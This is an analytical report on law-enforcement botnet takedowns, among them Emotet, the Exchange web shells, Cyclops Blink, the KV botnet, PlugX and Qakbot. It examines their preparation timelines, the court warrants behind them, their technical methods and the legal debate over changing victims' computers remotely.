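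Other parts are meant to save time. Proposals will follow standard templates, and the government is to automate steps where it can. The directors may also assume that a foreign group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, so they don't have to finish identifying its backers before acting. That helps with gangs like TrickBot's, whose links to Russian intelligence were long in doubt, but it also makes it easier to attack a foreign state's hackers by accident. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings about these risks of misattribution and escalation.

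The memorandum sets no deadline for deciding on a proposed operation. It gave the directors 60 days, until 11 October 2026, to write the operating procedures, and part of the workflow depends on a classified annex. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives at companies large enough to act at scale will accept the poorly defined legal and operational risks of taking part. A company like Microsoft has less reason than most to accept them, since it can already get a court order against a botnet in about a day, and the order helps protect it if something goes wrong.

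## Emotet, 2021: two years of preparation for one coordinated action

Cyber Command and Microsoft acted against TrickBot within weeks of each other, apparently without a joint plan, but its operators kept it running. Three months later, on 26 January 2021, authorities from eight countries worked together to take over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that had helped spread TrickBot. Their investigations had lasted from about 18 months to more than three years, depending on the country.

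### Why Emotet was hard to remove

Emotet first appeared in 2014 as malware that stole banking passwords. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes how it became a "loader", malware used mainly to install other malware. It reached Windows computers through infected Word documents sent by email, and its operators sold access to those computers to other criminal groups, including ransomware gangs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, a 2017 infection shut down a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost the district more than $1.4 million.

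Emotet's operators ran several hundred servers around the world. Some managed infected computers, some spread the malware and others served paying customers. Vumetric's *International Action Targets Emotet Crimeware* (2021) describes control servers arranged in tiers. An infected computer contacted a proxy, which passed its messages to a server further back, so police who seized the proxy still had to find that server.

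The botnet also had three separate parts, known as epochs. Two police investigators told the Dutch IT magazine Computable that each epoch had its own victims, servers and encryption keys, and that a computer in one could not communicate with the other two. Taking over one epoch would therefore have left the others working.

Seizing domain names would not have helped much. *Gefangen im Netz?* (Bertram 2022), a Frankfurt prosecutor's talk on the case, describes Emotet's infrastructure as based purely on IP addresses, which changed constantly. Many of the servers that delivered the malware were ordinary websites that the operators had hacked, apparently without the owners' knowledge.

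### When the investigation began

The two-year figure comes from Britain's National Crime Agency, which worked with its partners for "nearly two years" to map Emotet's servers, according to Wired-Gov's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021). Other countries started earlier or later.

| Date | Event | Time before the action |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The North Carolina school district contacts the FBI | More than 3 years |
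| August 2018 | German police and prosecutors open their case | About 29 months |
| Early 2019 | British investigators begin mapping the servers | Nearly 2 years |
| July 2019 | Dutch police and prosecutors open their case | About 18 months |
| April 2020 | Investigators have a clear picture of the servers | About 9 months |
| September 2020 | The operators move two of their three control servers to the Netherlands | About 4 months |
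| 26 January 2021 | Police take over the botnet | |

Preparation time therefore began in 2017 at the latest. The published accounts give no dates for the applications, which were made in several countries, or for the orders, so nobody outside the investigation can say when preparation time ended or how long the courts took.

### Finding the servers

The German case began when police analysts, by luck, learned of a server in Brazil that delivered malware connected with Emotet and had log files anyone could read. The logs pointed to a system in Germany, which prosecutors put under surveillance. That lead was a dead end, but police analysis of the malware produced better ones, and many more server wiretaps followed.

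These steps had to come one after another because investigators could not ask to tap a server before they had found it, and they often needed the data from one server to find the next. When a server was outside Germany, they also had to request its data from that country. BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021) reports that such requests gradually exposed more of the network in several European countries.

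The Dutch police opened their own case after a warning from the American authorities. They exchanged technical details with Cryptolaemus, a group of security specialists tracking Emotet, who signed confidentiality agreements. By April 2020, nine months into the Dutch investigation, combining the traffic police could see on the control servers with the specialists' knowledge of how the malware worked gave a good picture of the whole network.

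Investigators could trace the money at the same time. British investigators led this work, and ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet* reports that they followed $10.5 million through a single cryptocurrency platform over two years. The Emotet group had spent about $500,000 on infrastructure.

### Waiting for a way in

In April 2020 police knew a great deal about the servers but could only monitor them. The three main control servers were in Russia, and the Dutch police's hacking powers apply only within the Netherlands. A law that took effect in 2019 lets police secretly enter a computer when investigating an offence that carries at least four years in prison, and gives them wider powers when the maximum is eight years or more. The investigators told Computable that requests to other countries do not always succeed and often take a long time when they do.

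This problem went away in September 2020, when the operators moved two of the three control servers to the Netherlands. Dutch police then broke into them at night, when the operators were less active, in an operation involving dozens of specialists. From inside, the police could see how the operators started new campaigns and which servers they used.

As far as the public record shows, most of the five months between April and September passed because police lacked a lawful way into the servers, not because a court or ministry delayed them. Police could not have planned on the operators providing a way in. If the servers had stayed in Russia, the preparation might have lasted much longer, or police might have had to settle for a smaller operation.

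### Agreeing on one day

Much of the remaining work could run in parallel. Dutch and German police built their own control servers and prepared the file that would move infected computers to them. Meanwhile, prosecutors handled the legal work. Bertram describes a "hybrid" German court order that combined a seizure with technical measures to redirect traffic. The order also covered systems that investigators discovered later, so they would not need a new one whenever the operators changed an address. The "evergreen" wording that registries want for lists of domain names serves the same purpose.

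Germany also needed help from the Netherlands, Ukraine and Lithuania. Police powers differed between countries, and the Dutch hacking law was new, so the Frankfurt prosecutors wrote their requests together with the officials who would receive them. This probably took longer than writing alone, but it reduced the risk that a request would come back for correction shortly before the action. Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, organized regular conferences where the countries agreed on a common strategy. Because of the pandemic, many participants followed the day of action by video from their own countries.

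Police wanted to act everywhere at once to stop the operators from rebuilding. In the statement quoted by Vumetric, they called simultaneous action "necessary to be able to effectively dismantle the network". If Germany had seized its servers a week early, the operators would have noticed. They could then have used the remaining servers to send infected computers a new list of addresses, and the police's map of the network, which had taken years to make, would have been out of date. Every country therefore had to wait until the slowest one was ready, though it isn't clear from the accounts which country that was.

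On 26 January German authorities seized 17 servers in Germany, and police in the Netherlands, Lithuania and Ukraine seized others at Germany's request. Ukrainian police searched the premises of a suspect and two witnesses. The next day Europol and Eurojust announced the operation, which the Dutch called LadyBird. ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* mentions two arrests in Ukraine, but the Dutch investigators said there had been none so far.

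### The file that removed Emotet

Infected computers regularly checked Emotet's servers for updates. Police replaced the update with their own file, which the computers downloaded and ran like any other update. The new version contacted only police servers, so Emotet's operators could no longer send it commands.

Hasherezade and Segura (2021), two researchers at the security company Malwarebytes, analyzed the file. It checked the computer's clock, and until 25 April 2021 it ran much like ordinary Emotet but reported to the police. After that date it deleted the Windows service and the registry entry that started Emotet, then shut down. An early report gave the date as 25 March because the code numbers the months from zero.

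The police therefore left their version of Emotet running for 89 days. In a statement quoted in SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) explained that it wanted to identify the infected systems in order to secure evidence and help their owners clean them completely. The owners needed help because the file removed none of the other malware that Emotet had installed. The BKA passed the addresses it collected to Germany's cybersecurity agency, which asked internet providers to warn their customers. Emergency response teams in other countries received the addresses of victims there. Hasherezade and Segura suggested that the delay also gave system administrators time to look for further infections.

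More than 50,000 systems had contacted the police servers by mid-April, about 3% of the 1.6 million computers that, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, appeared to have been infected between 1 April 2020 and 17 January 2021. The larger figure is based on IP addresses collected over more than nine months, so it may count some computers several times and includes many that their owners had already cleaned.

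### Could German police change computers abroad?

When the file became public, BornCity's *Details of Emotet uninstallation by law enforcement officials* (2021) noted a discussion about whether German law allowed it. The news site Netzpolitik argued in *Emotet-Takedown* that the BKA had probably exceeded its powers, and called for a legal review. It accepted that the operation was a great success but said the end does not justify the means. In 2008, Germany's Constitutional Court had recognized a basic right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems. Police who alter a victim's computer interfere with that right, even if they improve it, and they need a law that permits the alteration.

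Most of the victims were also outside Germany. A German judge cannot authorize a search of a computer in, say, Brazil, and the eight participating countries could not consent for the others.

In defending the operation under German law, Bertram relies on the court orders and on an "annex competence", the idea that a power to do one thing includes the steps that necessarily go with it. On this reasoning, if police may seize a botnet's communications as evidence, they may also make the changes needed to redirect those communications. The BKA similarly presented the quarantine of the malware as part of a criminal investigation.

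The other answer is that the police acted within their own jurisdiction. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, foreign police replaced a file on servers there, and infected computers fetched it through an update the criminals had already programmed. The department said the operation affected only what Emotet's operators had installed, not the owners' own information. The American affidavit specifies that "foreign law enforcement agents, not FBI agents" replaced the malware. In the same month as the uninstallation, the FBI used a warrant to delete web shells from Exchange servers in the United States.

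The argument about evidence supports the redirection better than the deletion, because redirecting a computer produces evidence and removing the malware stops it. The argument about location is also weaker than it looks, since the police knew and intended that their file would run on computers in other countries. A court would be unlikely to accept the same reasoning from a criminal who put malware on a server at home and waited for foreigners to download it. In the police's favor, they changed very little on the computers, and leaving the computers alone would have left them open to Emotet's operators. But the file tried and failed to move itself to a temporary folder before shutting down. This error did no harm, but a similar one could in a more ambitious clean-up.

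A bill before the Bundestag in 2026 would give the BKA and the federal police explicit powers against cyberattacks, including redirecting traffic and deleting or changing data. The bill suggests that the existing law was not clear enough to rely on, though it doesn't prove that the BKA acted illegally in 2021.

### Emotet's return

The takedown worked very well at first. The security company G DATA had counted more than 800,000 versions of Emotet in 2020, and B2B Cyber Security (2021) reports that G DATA saw activity fall to almost zero after 27 January.

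Then researchers saw a new version of Emotet arriving on computers already infected with TrickBot, according to B2B Cyber Security's *BSI*. Spam campaigns followed. Accounts generally date the return to November 2021, which would mean the takedown's effect lasted about ten months. TrickBot, which Emotet had once installed for its customers, was now installing Emotet. The police had removed one botnet, but the other was still running and could supply Emotet's operators with victims.

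At the time of the takedown, John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, told Lyngaas of CyberScoop that success depends more on detaining the main people for a long time than on seizing servers. Emotet's return supports his view. Dutch police later joined other forces in Operation Endgame, a series of actions against several botnets and their operators.

### Would a quicker, partial action have done better?

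Many owners of infected computers would presumably have been better off if police had acted sooner. The 1.6 million computers appeared infected during almost exactly the period between the completion of the map and the takedown. Some were infected before April 2020, and an earlier action would not have saved all the rest. Police reduced the harm from waiting somewhat by warning victims. When they saw that a company was at risk of ransomware, they warned it as soon as possible through channels that did not reveal the investigation, even though keeping quiet could have helped them learn more about the criminals.

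Even so, a partial action in April 2020 would probably have done worse. Police could have seized servers in Germany and a few other countries, but the main control servers were in Russia. TrickBot's operators started replacing their lost servers within days, and Emotet's operators could probably have done much the same. Emotet's operators would also have learned that police were watching, and might never have moved their control servers to the Netherlands.

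The case for acting in autumn 2020 is stronger. Police were then inside two of the three control servers and might have been able to send their file to a large share of the infected computers up to four months earlier than they did. The operators would have kept the third server and could have started rebuilding from it. Whether acting then would have been worth that risk depends on when the file and the replacement servers were ready, and neither police force has published that date. If they were ready by November, police spent the last two months getting every country to act on the same day, while Emotet continued to infect computers.

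## Exchange web shells, 2021, and later warrants to clean victims' machines

Police removed Emotet through the servers that infected computers contacted. In April 2021 the FBI went further and, under a remote-access warrant, entered hundreds of privately owned email servers in the United States through back doors that hackers had left, then deleted the back doors.

### How a web shell works

Organizations that run Microsoft Exchange keep their email on their own servers, which also publish web pages so that employees can read their mail in a browser. In January 2021 Hafnium, a group that Microsoft believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, began exploiting flaws in Exchange that Microsoft had not yet fixed. The hackers used the flaws to put a small script, called a web shell, in a folder they could reach from the internet. They could then open the script's web address, enter a password,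 and copy mailboxes, install more malware or run other commands.

Patching the server closes the flaw but leaves the web shell in place. According to *DOJ Takes Novel Action to Remove State-Sponsored Hacking Group's Malicious Code* (2021), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Hafnium put web shells on as many servers as it could find in late February, while Microsoft was preparing its patch. The group could then return even after the owners installed the patch.

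### From Microsoft's report to the warrant

On 2 March 2021, Microsoft published its report on the attacks. Other hackers then targeted unpatched servers, and press reports suggested that at least 60,000 customers worldwide might be affected. On 10 March the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued joint advice on detecting the intruders. The Justice Department later said that many owners had removed web shells from thousands of computers. But a scan on 31 March showed that hundreds of shells from one of the early hacking groups were still in place.

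An FBI agent then asked the federal court in Houston for 14 days of access starting on about 9 April, according to the affidavit attached to the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021). The FBI needed no more than four or five days. On 13 April prosecutors asked the court to unseal the papers because the operation had ended and publicity would help them notify the owners.

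The authorization came 38 days after Microsoft's report and nine days after the scan. Since the affidavit mentions the scan, the agent must have applied between 31 March and about 9 April. Preparation therefore took 29 to 38 days, and the court's decision took at most nine, probably far fewer. During the first 29 days the government was also trying to persuade owners to clean their own servers, which needed no warrant. The agent may have started drafting the application in that time, but the scan provided an important argument for it, that persuasion had stopped working on the remaining owners.

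### What the FBI told the court

The FBI had a list of web shells and their passwords. For each one, it proposed to enter the password, copy the file and send the ordinary Windows delete command with the file's exact location. It had tested the command on its own server, where the command deleted the web shell and affected nothing else. FBI specialists had evaluated the code and briefed an outside expert on it. The agent did not name the expert or report the expert's opinion, so the briefing was weaker reassurance than an independent review.

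To meet the five-district requirement, the agent listed eight districts, based on public registration records and the apparent location of the servers' IP addresses.

A command that deletes one file is easy to explain to a judge and easy to test. Patching the servers would have been riskier, since an update can interrupt a company's email. But the narrow command left unpatched servers vulnerable and did not remove any other malware the hackers had installed, so the owners needed to hear about the operation.

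The agent asked to delay that notice until 9 May, 30 days after the first possible day of access, which is normally the longest delay the law allows. Hackers who learned of the plan could have altered the web shells or destroyed evidence before the FBI reached the shells. After the operation, the FBI emailed owners whose contact details were public and asked internet providers to notify the others.

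Morrison Foerster considered this more aggressive than earlier operations under Rule 41, which had typically targeted only the criminals' control infrastructure. Even in the 2011 Coreflood case, the FBI deleted malware only with written consent from the computers' owners.

### Cyclops Blink, 2022

Within a year the FBI used a similar warrant against Cyclops Blink, the successor to VPNFilter. WatchGuard, which made many of the infected firewalls, released a removal tool on 23 February 2022, the day British and American agencies published an advisory on the malware. According to TechTarget's *How the FBI took down the Cyclops Blink botnet* (2022), the number of known infected devices had fallen by only about 39% by 18 March. A court authorized the operation that day, 23 days after the advisory. The Justice Department (2022) announced it on 6 April.

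The FBI targeted only the firewalls that the Russian operators used to control the thousands of other infected devices. It had traced these firewalls to 26 IP addresses, 13 of them in the United States. Its commands confirmed that the malware was present, recorded each firewall's serial number, copied the list of control addresses, deleted the malware and changed the firewall's rules to keep the operators out. Some owners had let the FBI examine their devices, which helped it learn how to reach the others. SC Media's *DoJ disrupts Cyclops Blink Botnet, removes malware from victim devices* (2022) notes that the court order made the owners' consent unnecessary.

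Preparation took longer than the 23 days. By the time of the advisory, the FBI had identified hundreds of infected devices in the United States, and the Justice Department says it had begun contacting their owners.

### The KV botnet, 2023

On 24 May 2023 the United States and four allies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, was hiding its attacks on critical infrastructure behind hacked home and small-office routers. One network it used was the KV botnet. An FBI agent swore the *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* by telephone on 6 December, 196 days after the warning. Defense One (2024) reports that the judge signed the first warrant the same day.

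The FBI seems to have acted almost at once. Researchers at the network company Lumen saw the operators working for eight hours straight on 8 December and for nearly ten hours the next day, apparently trying to retake their routers. The researchers concluded that the government had acted just before this. The main part of the botnet stopped working, though a smaller cluster survived with at most half its devices.

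The FBI found infected routers by sending out the botnet's own commands, which only infected routers could respond to, and requesting the addresses of the machines they communicated with. It then sent each infected router in the United States commands to delete the malware and block the connections the botnet used. It had tested the procedure on every Cisco and NetGear model it had found in the network. Restarting a router would undo the blocking, and the hackers could then infect it again because the manufacturer no longer supported it.

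The KV warrant was broader than the one for the Exchange servers, which listed each web shell by its location. It listed some routers in southern Texas by address but also covered any other infected Cisco or NetGear router in the country that the FBI found by its stated method. This saves time when a botnet's membership keeps changing, but the judge never sees a full list of the routers, the problem the American Civil Liberties Union raised in 2016.

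Rule 41 does not mention deletion, which the agent also addressed. The agent argued that the government could have physically seized the routers because they were instruments of a crime, and that deleting the malware remotely was a less intrusive way to seize them, which owners could reverse.

The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* came out on 31 January 2024, 56 days after the warrant. The FBI had asked to delay notice by up to 60 days, so the gap reflects how long it wanted secrecy rather than the time the removal took.

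### PlugX, 2024: nine warrants in a row

PlugX is Windows malware that lets hackers steal files. Mustang Panda, another group working for the Chinese government, used a version that spread through USB drives. This version received commands from a single server, whose address was written into the malware's code. Sekoia, a French security company, found that the malware would remove itself from a computer if the server sent it a command to do so. French police then gained access to the server.

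According to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, the two countries divided the work by IP address. When an infected computer contacted the server, the server requested its address. If the address was American, the FBI and the French police sent the self-delete command. The American warrant covered only American computers, whereas in the Emotet case police had sent one file to victims everywhere. The Stack's *PlugX* suggests that about 20 other countries may have done the same for their own computers.

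The FBI obtained its first warrant on 28 August 2024. The FBI could clean a computer only when it was switched on and contacted the server, so the bureau kept applying for new 14-day warrants. The last of the nine expired on 3 January 2025, 128 days after the first began. Nine 14-day warrants add up to 126 days, so there was almost no gap between them. The Justice Department counted about 4,258 computers and networks cleaned, or roughly 33 a day. In December an FBI agent told the court that the rate was steady and that many infected computers remained, so the FBI probably stopped before it had reached them all.

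Preparation time is hard to measure here. The FBI had observed PlugX since at least 2012, which would put preparation at 12 years, but for most of that time nobody could use the malware's control server to remove it from infected computers. The FBI's figures for American computers contacting that server begin in September 2023, almost a year before the first warrant. An FBI official quoted by The Record said agents spent months identifying the infected computers.

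### Further operations, 2023 to 2026

Several other cases are public but less well dated. In 2023 a magistrate judge in Brooklyn authorized remote access to computers infected with Snake, Russian espionage malware. The prosecutors' file number on Forry's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for a Warrant* begins with 2018, which suggests about five years of investigation. In January 2024 the FBI neutralized a network of hundreds of routers used by Russian military intelligence, and the Justice Department (2024) announced the operation on 15 February. The operators of another Chinese botnet, with more than 200,000 devices, tried to stop the FBI during its operation but failed, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China*.

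On 7 April 2026 the Justice Department announced Operation Masquerade. Russian military intelligence had changed the settings of TP-Link routers so that they looked up domain names on Russian servers, which could send users to fake login pages. The FBI's commands restored the normal settings and closed the hackers' way in. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* cites Lumen's finding that the campaign began on a small scale in May 2025 and spread widely from early August, eight months before the announcement. The Justice Department did not give the date of the warrant in its announcement.

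The most recent case is Gootloader, malware that had been in use since 2018 and had played a part in ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, who lost about $28.8 million. Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame* (2026) dates the international action to 9–11 November 2026, and the Justice Department published *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) on 12 November. The servers cleaned in the American part included hacked WordPress sites. The court unsealed the warrants that week, but the department's announcement doesn't date them either.

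### The case for asking owners first

The FBI altered innocent owners' property without telling them. Techdirt accepted that the Exchange operation was fairly benign, but it attributed the FBI's restraint to the nature of the job rather than to good judgment. It expected a later operation to cause considerable damage. A reader of the article objected that an owner who checked a server after the FBI had deleted the web shell might find no trace and assume that nobody had ever broken in.

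The FBI answered that most of the remaining owners would never have removed the web shells themselves, because the files were hard to find or the owners lacked the skill. Later cases support this. After more than three weeks of public warnings and a free removal tool, most of the devices infected with Cyclops Blink still had it. Owners of routers in the KV botnet typically didn't know about the malware and had little reason to look, since the hackers used the routers mainly to attack other people. Those attacks also weaken an owner's claim to decide alone whether to allow a cleanup, because their victims would suffer most of the harm if the owner refused.

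The KV affidavit cites *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision that allows searches of property belonging to people who aren't suspected of a crime. The decision establishes that a judge may issue such a warrant, but not how much officers may change on the machines they search. Those changes have grown since 2021, from deleting one file to altering firewall rules and resetting a router's connection settings. The government says it tested the commands in advance and that owners can reverse the changes to their routers. It hasn't reported any damage, but the public has to rely mostly on the government's own account.

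Delaying notice to owners is harder to defend than cleaning their machines without consent. Owners of the Exchange servers waited days to be told. In the PlugX case, the FBI asked to delay notice until 11 January 2025, so someone whose computer it cleaned in late August may have waited more than four months to learn that Chinese hackers could have been reading their files. Those owners had good reason to want to change their passwords sooner. The FBI feared that publicity would prompt the hackers to change the malware on the remaining computers, but this risk was probably smaller than in the other cases because French police already had access to the only server that this version of PlugX contacted.

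### Whether repetition saved time

| Operation | Public disclosure | First warrant | Announcement | Disclosure to warrant | Warrant to announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 2 March 2021 | About 9 April 2021 | 13 April 2021 | 38 days | 4 days |
| Cyclops Blink | 23 February 2022 | 18 March 2022 | 6 April 2022 | 23 days | 19 days |
| KV botnet | 24 May 2023 | 6 December 2023 | 31 January 2024 | 196 days | 56 days |
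| PlugX | Malware known since at least 2012 | 28 August 2024 | 14 January 2025 | Not comparable | 139 days |

The PlugX announcement date comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*, which says the FBI filed its affidavit on 14 January. The agent had sworn it in December, so 14 January must be the day it became public.

These dates do not suggest that preparation became shorter, but public disclosure is an imperfect starting point. The May 2023 warning was about Volt Typhoon's use of hacked routers in general, and researchers did not publicly connect the KV botnet to the group until mid-December (Paganini, 2023, *China-linked APT Volt Typhoon linked to KV-Botnet*). The FBI had its warrant about a week before that.

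The legal work probably did get quicker. The KV and PlugX affidavits share whole paragraphs on the law, secrecy and notifying owners, and in both cases the agent could swear the affidavit by telephone. But an agent can't copy the technical work from an earlier case. The FBI had to find the infected machines, learn how to send them commands, and test those commands on each kind of device. Exchange was technically simple, with one type of server, known passwords and one file to delete. It was also urgent, because many groups of hackers were exploiting the same flaws. With a quiet espionage network, the FBI may prefer to watch before it reveals what it knows.

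The FBI saved time when it returned to the same malware. After the first PlugX warrant, the agent needed little more than an updated count of infected computers to ask for another two weeks.

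## Qakbot, 2023: warrants and removal within a week

In August 2023 the FBI used a remote-access warrant against Qakbot, a botnet of about 700,000 computers, including some 200,000 in the United States. A judge signed the warrant on a Monday, and the FBI began removing the malware that Friday.

Criminals had used Qakbot since 2008. It reached Windows computers mainly through spam emails with malicious attachments or links. Its operators then gave ransomware gangs such as Conti and Black Basta access to those computers in return for a share of the ransoms. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the operators received fees on about $58 million in ransoms between October 2021 and April 2023.

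### What the FBI did before it went to court

The FBI had been investigating Qakbot since 2011, according to The Record's *US, European agencies dismantle Qakbot network used for ransomware and scams*. As with PlugX, those 12 years are a poor measure of how long the takedown itself took to prepare. The affidavits don't give a starting date for that preparation, though they date some of the later steps.

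The FBI's *Application and Affidavit for a Seizure Warrant* (2023) describes undercover work in May 2022, after a ransomware gang attacked a Chicago law firm through Qakbot. A person known in the affidavit as "admin" asked an FBI informant to find contact details for the firm. On 12 May one of the firm's owners let the FBI use his identity, and the informant passed on an undercover agent's phone number. The extortionists called that number four times on 20 May. "Admin" paid the informant about $150 in bitcoin, and the FBI traced the payment to a group of addresses linked to Qakbot.

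The FBI also got into computers that the operators used. None of the affidavits gives a date for this, but the FBI's *Application for Warrant by Telephone Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703* (2023) shows that the FBI had access by June 2023, when it was testing some of the operators' servers, which it had found through those computers. It may have had access much earlier, because its count of infected computers starts in September 2022. But it could also have made that count later from old records, and the Justice Department has blacked out the explanation.

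| Date | Event | Time from the first warrant |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | The FBI begins investigating Qakbot | About 12 years before |
| 12 May 2022 | A ransomware victim lets the FBI use his identity | 466 days before |
| September 2022 | The count of infected computers starts | About 11 months before |
| 15 June 2023 | The count ends | 67 days before |
| 21 August, 11:40 a.m. | The judge signs the remote-access warrant | |
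| 23 August | The court approves warrants for stored data and cryptocurrency | 2 days after |
| 25 August | The FBI and its partners act | 4 days after |
| 29 August | The Justice Department announces the operation | 8 days after |

Preparation therefore took at least 466 days, and the FBI had access to the operators' computers for at least the last seven weeks. It needed some of that time to write and test the software it would send to victims, and police in other countries also had to prepare. The affidavits don't show which took longer.

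Waiting cost some money, because on 22 and 30 June the operators moved about 12 bitcoin out of ten addresses that an FBI agent later described to the court. The bitcoin was worth roughly $300,000 at the price the agent gave. The cost to people whose computers Qakbot infected that summer was probably higher, but nobody has published a figure.

### How the FBI removed the malware

Qakbot had three tiers of servers. The first tier consisted of victims' computers on which the operators had installed an extra module, called a "supernode", that relayed messages. The operators rented servers outside the United States for the second and third tiers, and the third tier controlled the botnet. Each infected computer had a list of 10 to 20 first-tier machines and tried to contact them every one to four minutes.

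An FBI agent set out the plan in an affidavit that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) has released with some passages blacked out:

1. The FBI would identify the current first-tier machines.
2. Using Qakbot's own commands and encryption keys, it would tell each of them to replace the supernode module with an FBI version. This version had a new key, so the operators could no longer communicate with the machine.
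3. It would tell those machines to send their traffic to an FBI server instead of the second tier.
4. When an infected computer checked in, the FBI server would tell it to download a file that uninstalled Qakbot.

Officials told The Record the file was an update that removed Qakbot from a computer's memory. It did not remove other malware, including any password stealers Qakbot had already installed. The FBI said owners would not notice the operation.

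Because the computers checked in frequently, one that was switched on could receive the file within minutes. Unlike in the Emotet case, the FBI sent the commands itself, so it needed a warrant for the American computers.

### Why one warrant was not enough

The operation affected victims' computers, hosting companies and the operators' money, and American law has a different procedure for each.

| Permission | Signed | What it allowed |
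|---|---|---|
| Remote-access warrant | 21 August | Changing the malware on infected computers in the United States and copying limited data from them |
| Stored-data warrant under 18 U.S.C. § 2703 | 23 August | Making a hosting company hand over the contents of the operators' servers |
| Seizure warrant | 23 August | Moving cryptocurrency from 20 of the operators' wallets to the government's |
| Pen-register and trap-and-trace orders | Date not public | Recording the addresses of computers that contacted the FBI's server |

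The remote-access rule covers computers that criminals have damaged, so it would not have applied to servers that the operators rented. The FBI had found eight such servers in the United States, at four hosting companies, and requested one warrant per company. One server ran 12 virtual machines, which the operators most likely used to test whether different antivirus programs would detect Qakbot. Another apparently held 333 gigabytes of data from a victim's email server.

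The companies had ten days to deliver the data, so it could arrive after the takedown. The removal did not depend on these warrants, which were for collecting evidence. The court also barred the companies from telling their customers about the warrants for up to a year, because the operators might otherwise have destroyed evidence or changed their methods.

The agent asked for a warrant to seize the cryptocurrency, instead of a restraining order, because the operators could easily have moved the money. The FBI had found the wallet details on an operator's computer, in a file called "license.txt" in a folder normally used for Windows updates. It told the court that its staff would carry out the seizure online without outside help. It had presumably found the keys or recovery phrases that let a person control a wallet, though the public version of the affidavit does not confirm this.

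The extra applications don't seem to have delayed anything. They shared whole paragraphs about Qakbot, and the court approved each one on the day the agent swore to it.

### What approval by telephone saved

The agents swore all three published affidavits by telephone. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2023) was signed at 11:40 a.m., so the formal decision took no more than a morning. The judge may have seen a draft earlier, but the file would not show that.

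Applying by telephone probably saved an hour or two each time, since the FBI office that led the case and the court are both in Los Angeles. It would have mattered more at night or if the agents had been far from the court, but the judge signed the first warrant on a Monday morning, and the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Warrant by Telephone Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703* (2023) shows a signing time of 2:29 p.m. on the Wednesday.

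The four days between the first warrant and the action were probably for coordination between countries. Latvian police took down servers on 25 August to coincide with the other countries' actions. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and Romania also took part. The FBI could get its warrant early with little risk because it had 14 days to use it.

### Computers the judge could not see

The warrant covered any computer in the United States that was infected with Qakbot and communicating with the botnet, without listing the computers individually. Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely* (2023) objects that this let the FBI target any device it could reach, probably without knowing which ones were infected. The article assumes that agents broke into Qakbot's central infrastructure only four days after the warrant.

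The affidavit contradicts that assumption. The FBI already had access to the operators' computers and a list of about 700,000 infected IP addresses. The file was also unlikely to reach an uninfected computer, because only a computer with Qakbot's keys could communicate with the servers. Techdirt's point about the judge is stronger, because the judge never saw a full list of the computers, as was also the case with the KV botnet.

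The authority to remove the malware is also hard to find in the warrant. The items to seize include encryption keys, server lists, IP addresses and routing information. The warrant forbids altering how the computers work "except as provided in the accompanying affidavit", and the permission to send the uninstaller is in that affidavit. The agent presented the uninstaller partly as a way to find out whether the operators still controlled a computer. This made the removal look like part of a search, although its main purpose was plainly to disable the botnet.

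The warrant didn't cover computers abroad, which were about 500,000 of the 700,000 infected. The agent told the judge that victims worldwide would download the file, but cited no legal authority for those outside the United States. The six partner countries could perhaps approve the removal on their own territory, but the security company Secureworks told The Record that Qakbot was on devices in nearly every country. Asking every country would have taken far longer than a week and risked a leak. The FBI and French police later avoided this problem when they removed PlugX by dividing the computers by country.

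### The numbers

The 700,000 figure counts IP addresses with an active infection at some point between September 2022 and 15 June 2023, not computers the FBI cleaned. Krebs on Security (2023) reported on 29 August that the operation had removed Qakbot from tens of thousands of machines. Many of the other computers had probably lost the malware before August or were switched off. Like the Emotet count, the figure may also include some computers more than once.

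The damage estimates differ too. The agent told the court on 21 August that the victims identified by the FBI had lost tens of millions of dollars. Eight days later the Justice Department put the damage at hundreds of millions. The second figure may include victims the FBI had not identified, but the department did not explain how it made the estimate.

The department also announced that it had seized more than $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. A little over half was bitcoin, which the FBI could move itself. Most of the rest was USDC and USDT, two tokens pegged to the dollar, which the government had frozen but not yet taken. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Forfeiture* (2025), the government received the USDC on 27 October 2023, 63 days after the action. It obtained the USDT under another warrant, issued in July 2024, 11 months after the freeze.

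To help victims, the FBI gave stolen passwords to Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether their account details have leaked. Shadowserver sent data on past infections to 201 national response teams, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Resources for Victims of the Qakbot Malware*.

### Qakbot after the takedown

The announcement mentioned no arrests, and officials declined to say whether police had made any. Cisco Talos found that some of the people behind Qakbot's attacks had started a phishing campaign in early August 2023 that continued through the takedown, delivering ransomware called Ransom Knight. It concluded that the FBI had not disrupted the group's means of sending phishing emails.

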